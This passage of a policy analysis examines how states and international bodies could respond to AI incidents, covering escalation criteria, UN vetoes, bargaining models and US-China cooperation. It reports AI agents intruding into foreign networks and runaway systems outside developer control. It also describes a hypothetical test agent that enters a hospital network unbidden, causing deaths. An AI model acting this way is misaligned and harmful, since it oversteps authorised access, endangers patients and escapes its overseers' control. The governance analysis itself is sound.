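The first two criteria are whether AI helped cause the incident and whether existing rules exclude it, as they often exclude military systems. The third requires escalation, even without confirmed harm, if a model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, if someone stole its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or if the developer lost control of it. The fourth groups incidents with the same cause. The others cover how severe the harm is, whether containing it requires other countries' help,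 whether it crosses borders and cannot be reversed, and whether a near miss revealed a wider danger.

The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The escalated incidents included a state-sponsored spying operation that used AI and the spread of a large number of sexual deepfakes, no single one of which would have been serious enough to escalate. One discarded incident involved military targeting, which was outside the scope. A major power could therefore avoid the procedure by showing that the system belonged to its armed forces.

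If the Medicare intrusion counts as "loss of developer control", it calls for immediate escalation, although the harm was slight. Otherwise it would probably be an alert at most. The criterion for grouping incidents might give a clearer result. OpenAI reported many incidents to other organisations, and those with a common cause would be assessed together, however trivial each one was.

Gomez and colleagues argue that existing laws take effect too late. Under California's law, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only once it has caused harm. They also found that their own criteria handled continuous harms badly. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs of conditions such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such a problem has no starting date and always crosses borders, so the criteria would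 either trigger a permanent alert or miss it. The researchers suggest following banks, which accept a normal level of fraud losses and respond when losses rise above it. Governments could do the same with small intrusions by AI agents.

The strongest criticism of the criteria is that they do not give anyone the authority to apply them. P, the home state of the developer in Norland's case, could work through the same eight questions and conclude that the incident needed no response. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that the criteria cannot work unless it is clear what counts as an incident and who holds the data. This partly answers the criticism, because shared definitions would make P's conclusion easier to challenge, but the important data would still be in P.

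*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, focuses more on authority. It argues that rapid progress may become possible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction becomes too great. Officials, regulators or technical experts can then sometimes get past the usual vetoes, but if others dispute their authority, the response fragments or stalls. Crises seldom create new procedures from nothing, so organisations need to prepare them beforehand.

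Chatham House recommends protocols that existing organisations can start without waiting for states to reach consensus. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write one for cross-border AI incidents. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. The WHO's emergency declarations show that an official can act over governments' objections if states have granted that power beforehand.

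Such protocols would speed up calls, meetings and technical advice. They could not make a government release a company's records, and a major power could deny that the organisation had any authority over the matter. Chatham House argues that a crisis could lead to binding rules if the people involved are well prepared. The paper appeared in March 2026, before the summer's incidents became public. Those incidents led to new meetings and promises but no binding international rules, though the incidents were probably too small to test the argument.

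Two other papers each cover part of the problem. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) matches kinds of loss of control to proportionate responses. It acknowledges that it does not address international coordination, even though copies of a runaway system would almost certainly spread across borders. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes standard procedures for joint investigations and collecting evidence abroad. It cites the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime as a precedent, but neither China nor Russia has joined that convention.

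China has begun to plan for AI emergencies at home. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) quotes Xi Jinping's call in April 2025 for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". This helps explain the Chinese ambassador's 2026 appeal at the Security Council for emergency response, although a domestic system would not oblige China to help a foreign victim.

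### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who detects | Who decides | By what vote | Responses allowed | If the accused is a major power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | The Authority's inspectors | Left unclear between the Authority and the UN | No veto; no majority stated | Penalties fixed in advance | No protection on paper, but punishment might mean war |
| Agency copied from the IAEA | Inspectors, helped by national intelligence | A governing board | Simple majority | A finding and referral to the Security Council | A permanent member can veto measures and might be exempt from inspection |
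| Scher and colleagues | Intelligence services, a technical body and whistleblowers | The United States and China | Consensus | Monitoring, loss of hardware and sanctions; force by a single state | The United States or China can block an inspection, and the other can then act alone |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Intelligence services, perhaps with inspections | Each state for itself | None | Sabotage, rising to armed attack | It is the intended target and may retaliate |
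| Gomez and colleagues | Whoever holds the data, often the developer | Whoever applies the criteria | None | Coordination, or an alert | No special rule, but military systems may fall outside the scope |
| Chatham House | Organisations working in the affected field | The same organisations | Each organisation's own rules | Emergency coordination within existing powers | It can dispute their authority and withhold help |

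### Which proposals need Washington and Beijing

MIRI's draft depends on the United States and China from the start, because they would be the only members of its Executive Council. MIRI estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not restrain anyone else, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

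An AI agency modeled on the IAEA could open without the United States or China. The IAEA began work in 1957, and China did not join until 1984. But without those two countries, the AI agency could not inspect most of the leading developers, so it might spend its first years examining companies that were not causing the serious incidents.

The other proposals are presented as needing less agreement. Deterrence requires only that rivals believe each other's threats, though they would have to negotiate its safeguards. Chatham House's protocols can begin within existing organisations. The Financial Stability Board includes the United States and China, but it works by consensus and cannot bind its members, so either government could obstruct a joint response.

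Any group of countries could adopt the criteria of Gomez and colleagues now. Australia, the EU and a few others could agree on what counts as an escalation and warn each other the same day one occurred. They could also refuse to buy from a developer that withheld its records, which might work well against a company that needed their markets. A company that sold mainly at home, or a government using its own AI system, would have much less reason to respond.

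## Does disagreement among the powers prevent escalation?

The existing proposals either depend on Washington and Beijing or cannot compel them. A pessimist could conclude that the response to a serious AI incident will never get beyond talks. The argument has four premises:

1. Some AI incidents need a stronger response than consultation.
2. Every stronger response needs the major powers' consent.
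3. The states that host the leading developers can veto such a response.
4. No state will consent to measures against its own developers.

If all four premises are true, an incident caused by an American or Chinese developer will never get a strong response, even when it needs one. The premise that some incidents need more than talks is hard to deny, but the other three hold only for some responses and some incidents.

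### When talks are not enough

The incidents of 2026 are only weak evidence that talks can fail. OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in without pressure from any foreign government, and Australia eventually got an explanation. A developer's home state also has reason to stop a runaway agent, because the agent might enter that state's networks next.

But the two governments want the same thing only while the agent is running. Once it has stopped, the victim wants records and compensation, and the home state may prefer to protect its company. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, described a similar problem in *After Detection—What?* (1961), when governments were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests. He pointed out that the risk of detection deters nobody unless a penalty follows, so states should study how a violator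 might escape the penalty as well as how it might hide the test.

Iklé's earlier memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), considered four possible consequences of a violation. World opinion might turn against the violator, or the injured country might react politically, take military steps to restore the position it would have had without the agreement, or go further. Iklé had little faith in world opinion because "memory is so short", as quoted in Roberts's *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (2001). He also thought restoration was a poor deterrent, because a country caught cheating might end up no worse off than if it had complied.

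The same is true of a careless developer. Suppose a company's agents do $1 million of damage to each of four foreign networks, and only one victim finds out. If the company pays only for that victim's repairs, it pays $1 million for $4 million of damage. It would have to pay that victim four times the damage to lose as much as it cost all four. Iklé was writing about deliberate cheating, though, and a heavy penalty for an honest accident would discourage companies from reporting the next one. It makes more sense to reserve the heavy penalty for companies that conceal an incident.

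Iklé also gave a reason to doubt that vetoes are the main obstacle. He expected injured governments to hold back even when they were free to act, because they might not want to endanger "long-term policies which seem more promising and important than countering an accomplished evasion". He thought effective deterrence required a "double sacrifice", in which the injured country spent more on defence and risked a faster arms race. Australia would have faced a milder version of this if it had banned OpenAI's products over the Medicare portal intrusion, because it would have lost the use of them and quarrelled with its main ally. Australia never asked the Security Council to respond to the intrusion, so no permanent member vetoed a response.

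Other states may be even less willing to help with enforcement. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern governments had shown little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments little in Iraq's. Members of a treaty may not help enforce it when a violation doesn't endanger them. AI incidents might be different because hospitals and ports in many countries use the same software, so a flaw that an agent exploits in one endangers the rest.

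### Acting without the other powers' consent

Some stronger steps do not need the major powers' consent. In September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted 23 to three to report Iran to the Security Council, although Russia and China voted against it. In 2018, despite Russian and Chinese objections, the members of the chemical weapons treaty gave its staff the power to identify who was responsible for attacks in Syria. Any government can also close its own market to a foreign developer. But only the Security Council can oblige every state to take part.

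The General Assembly has no veto, but it is also divided. In November 2026 its economic committee, the Second Committee, adopted a Russian draft resolution on civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to the Russian technology site CNews. Western states opposed the draft, which warned against letting a few companies and states monopolise AI. The committee needed only a simple majority to adopt it. The full Assembly needs two-thirds of the votes cast for or against to make recommendations on peace and security, which would have been 91 of the 136 here.

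A government's ability to act outside the Council can also change what the Council agrees to. *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten 2001) models bargaining between a superpower and states that hold vetoes. A superpower that can act alone or with an ally can get agreements that the others would otherwise veto, though usually not the one it wants most.

### A bargaining example

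Suppose the possible responses to an AI incident run from 0 to 10. At 0, the status quo, nothing happens. At 2, the developer's home state gives a written explanation. At 4, outside investigators read the logs. At 6, the company has to suspend the model abroad, and at 8, every state stops trading with the company. One power wants to enforce a response of 8. Another, which holds a veto, wants 2. Each power loses one point for every unit between its preferred response and the actual one.

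If the Council does nothing, the veto-holder loses 2 points, so it will accept any deal under which it loses no more than that, which means a response from 0 to 4. The enforcing power loses 8 points if the Council does nothing, so almost any deal is better for it. The two can therefore agree on a response in that range, which at most lets investigators read the logs.

Now suppose the enforcing power can impose 8 without the Council and would lose only 3 points, in trade and goodwill, by doing so. It will therefore reject any deal below 5. The veto-holder would lose 6 points if the other power imposed 8, so it will accept any deal up to 8. They can now agree on a response between 5 and 8. The veto-holder can still block a resolution, but that no longer keeps the response at 0.

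| Cost of acting alone | Deals the enforcing power accepts | Deals the veto-holder accepts | Deals both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot act alone | 0 to 10 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| 3 | 5 to 10 | 0 to 8 | 5 to 8 |
| 6 | 2 to 10 | 0 to 8 | 2 to 8 |
| 9 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |

Even if the enforcing power would lose 6 points by carrying out its threat, the veto-holder has to take the threat seriously, because the enforcing power would lose 8 by doing nothing. If carrying out the threat would lose it 9 points, the enforcing power would rather do nothing, and a veto-holder that knows this can ignore the threat.

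The veto-holder may not know how much the enforcing power would lose by acting alone. Suppose that loss is 3 points, but the veto-holder thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the enforcing power will act. The veto-holder then expects to lose 2.4 points by refusing a deal, so it will accept nothing above 4.4, while the enforcing power wants at least 5. The talks fail and the enforcing power acts alone, losing 3 points while the veto-holder loses 6. A deal at 6 would have limited their losses to 2 and 4. Voeten also finds that uncertainty about the threat can lead to unilateral action that nobody wanted.

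The Council's bargaining over Iraq went through both stages. The Council unanimously ordered tougher inspections in November 2002, while the United States was openly preparing for war. France, Russia and China would probably not have accepted the inspections without that threat. Four months later, talks on a further resolution failed, and the United States invaded without one.

One disadvantage of acting alone is losing other countries' support. Thompson argues in *Coercion Through IOs* that powerful states go to the Council because its members have diverse interests. If these members approve a coercive policy, foreign governments and publics can infer that the coercing state's intentions are acceptable and the consequences will be tolerable, whereas a state that acts alone has to persuade them some other way.

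### Why a nuclear-armed state is harder to threaten

No government would risk nuclear war over a disabled hospital. The cost of a military response against a nuclear-armed state would be far above 8, so a threat to use force would not be credible.

Economic pressure is easier to apply, but a large state can retaliate. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which factories abroad need to make magnets. Within weeks the United States agreed to suspend for a year a new rule extending its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, and China suspended its new controls in return. Western governments have imposed heavy sanctions on Russia since 2022, which shows that they can punish a nuclear-armed permanent member of the UN Security Council. But years of sanctions did not make Russia withdraw from Ukraine.

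The example may also overstate how useful it is to act alone, because in it a determined power could impose any response. The United States can stop selling chips to a Chinese developer, but it needs help from someone in China to obtain that developer's logs.

If the accused state holds the veto, it may want a response of 0 rather than 2. If it does, and no state can act alone, it will block any response.

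A small threat may work better than a large one in these cases. Suppose the injured power wants a response of 8 but can impose only 5, by closing its own market to the company. It would lose 3 points because the response falls short and 1 more from closing the market, so it would accept any deal at 4 or above. An accused state that wanted 0 would lose 5 points, so it would accept any deal up to 5. The two could agree to let investigators read the logs, which is the response at 4.

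This only works if the injured power has a market the company needs. According to Bell et al. (2023), American policy against the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded partly because the country's military and economic power and its strength in civilian nuclear energy let it change other states' incentives. The United States has similar influence over AI through its chips, and the EU and India have large markets. Most countries whose hospitals might suffer an AI incident have neither important chips nor a large market.

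### Which state has to answer

The United States and China host the leading developers and hold vetoes, but the developer's home state is not always the state held responsible for an incident. France blamed Iran, which has no veto, for the attack on French refrigerators. The case against Iran would be the same even if the hackers used a Chinese model, as Bessent claimed. Criminals could also download an American or Chinese model and run it from a country without a veto, in which case Washington and Beijing might both want a strong response.

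The two Cold War superpowers cooperated in this way against the spread of nuclear weapons. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines two explanations of why so few countries have the bomb. The first is that most states gave up nuclear weapons willingly as part of a bargain, and the second is that the United States and the Soviet Union ran a cartel that prevented everyone else from getting them. Coe and Vaynman argue that neither explanation is sufficient alone. The superpowers had to coerce the few states that would have built the bomb whatever the rest did, and this was feasible only because most states complied voluntarily.

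The superpowers worked together partly to share the burden and partly so that neither could exploit the other's restraint. Coe and Vaynman trace the cooperation to the trouble that France and China caused their allies after getting the bomb. They support this with the history of the treaty negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted to states that stayed out of the treaty or broke it.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes this explanation in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). He thinks that Moscow worried mainly about a German bomb, and that the superpowers came to terms because each could by then destroy the other. If he is right, the United States and China might cooperate once both feel vulnerable enough to AI, even if neither has had trouble with an ally. Both governments' alarm over the Mythos model is one sign of this. Before the September summit, Bessent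 said the two sides had discussed uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. Neither government has much reason to protect a criminal group that could attack hospitals in its own country.

In the same forum, Julia Macdonald asked whether China would be as willing to cooperate with the United States as the Soviet Union had been. The evidence on AI is mixed. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI research centre in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers showed almost no support for formal talks with China on governing AI. Four months later the two governments agreed on the incident channel. But VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says China is near enough to the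 United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition among the great powers is eroding their cooperation on nuclear weapons too.

An American-Chinese cartel would also need to offer other countries something. The nuclear treaty promised its members help with peaceful nuclear technology. The 79 votes for Russia's draft, which called for wider access to AI in developing countries, suggest that many governments want a similar promise. Without such a promise, the two powers might have to coerce many more states than the Cold War superpowers did.

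The United States and the Soviet Union used the cartel to restrain other countries while keeping their own nuclear arsenals. Their cooperation therefore gives little reason to expect Washington or Beijing to allow international penalties against its own leading developers.

### Measures against a country's own developers

The United States rejects international control of AI, and China has resisted outside scrutiny of its conduct, but both governments sometimes discipline their own companies. In 2022 China fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion for mishandling data. Trump opposed new rules that might slow AI development, but said before the September summit that American authorities could intervene when necessary, Arab48 reported. An injured state may therefore get a strong response if the company's home state imposes it under domestic law and nobody calls it an international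 penalty.

The developers may not object to all of this. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei asked the Council for stronger verification systems, and that Altman said the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone". But they were asking for rules that would apply to their competitors too, and a company could sincerely want those and still fight a penalty that applied only to itself.

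A home state is more likely to act if it can avoid admitting fault. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that states caught working towards a bomb are more likely to stop if they can deny having broken the rules. Much nuclear technology also has peaceful uses, so a government can give up a suspicious plant without telling its public that it has backed down. The Soviet Union stopped its suspicious radar tests in the 1970s without admitting a violation. Almost all AI technology has peaceful uses, so a government could order a developer to shut down an agent, change its tests and pay the victim, and describe all of it as routine maintenance.

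Iklé would have recognised the drawback of a secret settlement. Other developers learn nothing from it, and the next victim does not know that the same company has caused a similar incident before. An injured government could reduce this problem by offering to settle privately by a deadline and publishing its evidence if the other side missed the deadline. The home state would then have a reason to settle quickly, but only if the evidence was good.

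The pessimistic argument therefore holds in fewer cases than it first seems to. If an American or Chinese developer causes serious harm and its government refuses to act, no international body can force that government to. Other states can still impose penalties, but they may not get the records or the change in conduct they want.

### A disabled hospital

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, and the agent enters a foreign hospital's network in search of data. It shuts down the system that doctors use for patient records and drug orders. Ambulances have to go elsewhere, and three patients die. Nobody told the agent to enter the network, and it may still hold passwords for other hospitals.

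The table gives the step each government would probably favour, judging by its past conduct.

| Developer and hospital | United States | China | Russia | United Kingdom and France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American developer, Chinese hospital | Notification and private technical talks | A public demand for an explanation, perhaps at the Security Council | Public criticism of Washington | Consultation, with an offer of technical help |
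| Chinese developer, American hospital | Public attribution, then its own sanctions or chip controls | Private consultation and a demand for evidence | Consultation; opposition to sanctions | Joint attribution if they find the evidence convincing |
| American developer, hospital in a third state | Talks between the company and the victim | Discussion at the UN | A body that works by consensus | Consultation, with possible EU action against the company |
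| Chinese developer, hospital in a third state | Public attribution | Talks with the victim and an offer of aid | A body that works by consensus | Consultation, then perhaps joint attribution |

If an AI incident involved an American developer and a Chinese hospital, Washington would have a strong reason to warn Beijing quickly, because silence could make an accident look like an attack. The direct channel for such warnings may not be ready, since the two governments were still developing it on 12 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). After the warning, the United States would probably want private talks and resist handing over the company's records.

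China would be unlikely to keep the matter private. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The United States said it had hit the wrong building because of outdated maps, but China never accepted that the bombing was an accident. China called an emergency meeting of the Security Council, suspended military contacts and demanded an apology, an investigation and punishment of those responsible. The United States apologised and later paid $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the victims and their families, a payment it described as voluntary. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

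After the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China got an apology, money and some disciplinary action against those responsible, even though the United States could have vetoed any Security Council measure against itself. China might get as much after an AI incident at a hospital. It would probably not ask the Council to investigate the developer's records, because another state could use the precedent against a Chinese company.

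If the developer were Chinese and the hospital American, the two governments would probably swap positions. China would ask for evidence and private talks, and point out that it had not ordered the intrusion. The United States would face strong domestic pressure to name the developer and punish it. It can already restrict the company's access to chips, and Bessent's remarks about the French refrigerators suggest that it might make an accusation before it had the evidence.

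Punishing the developer first could be a mistake. As long as the agent might still hold passwords for other hospitals, American engineers would need to know what it had done, and the developer's logs would be the best source. China would have less reason to share them after new sanctions. Washington could delay its penalties for a few days if Beijing preserved the logs and answered urgent questions. A president facing three deaths and an angry Congress might find even that delay hard to defend.

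If an AI incident affected a hospital in a third state, that state's own power would matter most. If the hospital were in India, the government could threaten to shut the developer out of a very large market. It would probably start with direct talks, because it cooperates with Washington, trades heavily with Beijing and recognises only UN sanctions. India's ambassador told the Security Council in November that the use of new technology in conflicts must respect sovereignty, ETV Bharat reported. That remark did not cover civilian accidents, but India would probably make the same argument about a foreign AI agent in one of its hospitals.

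A poorer country would have more trouble getting an answer. If the developer were American, China might support a public meeting, partly to embarrass the United States. If the developer were Chinese, the United States might support one, partly to embarrass China. The poorer country would gain publicity but might lose aid or trade from the country it accused. It could reduce that risk by asking for help without blaming anyone, as the West African presidents did over Ebola in 2014. The United States and China could then both vote to send engineers and equipment. Such a resolution might get the hospital working again, but it would not oblige the developer's government to explain why three patients had died.
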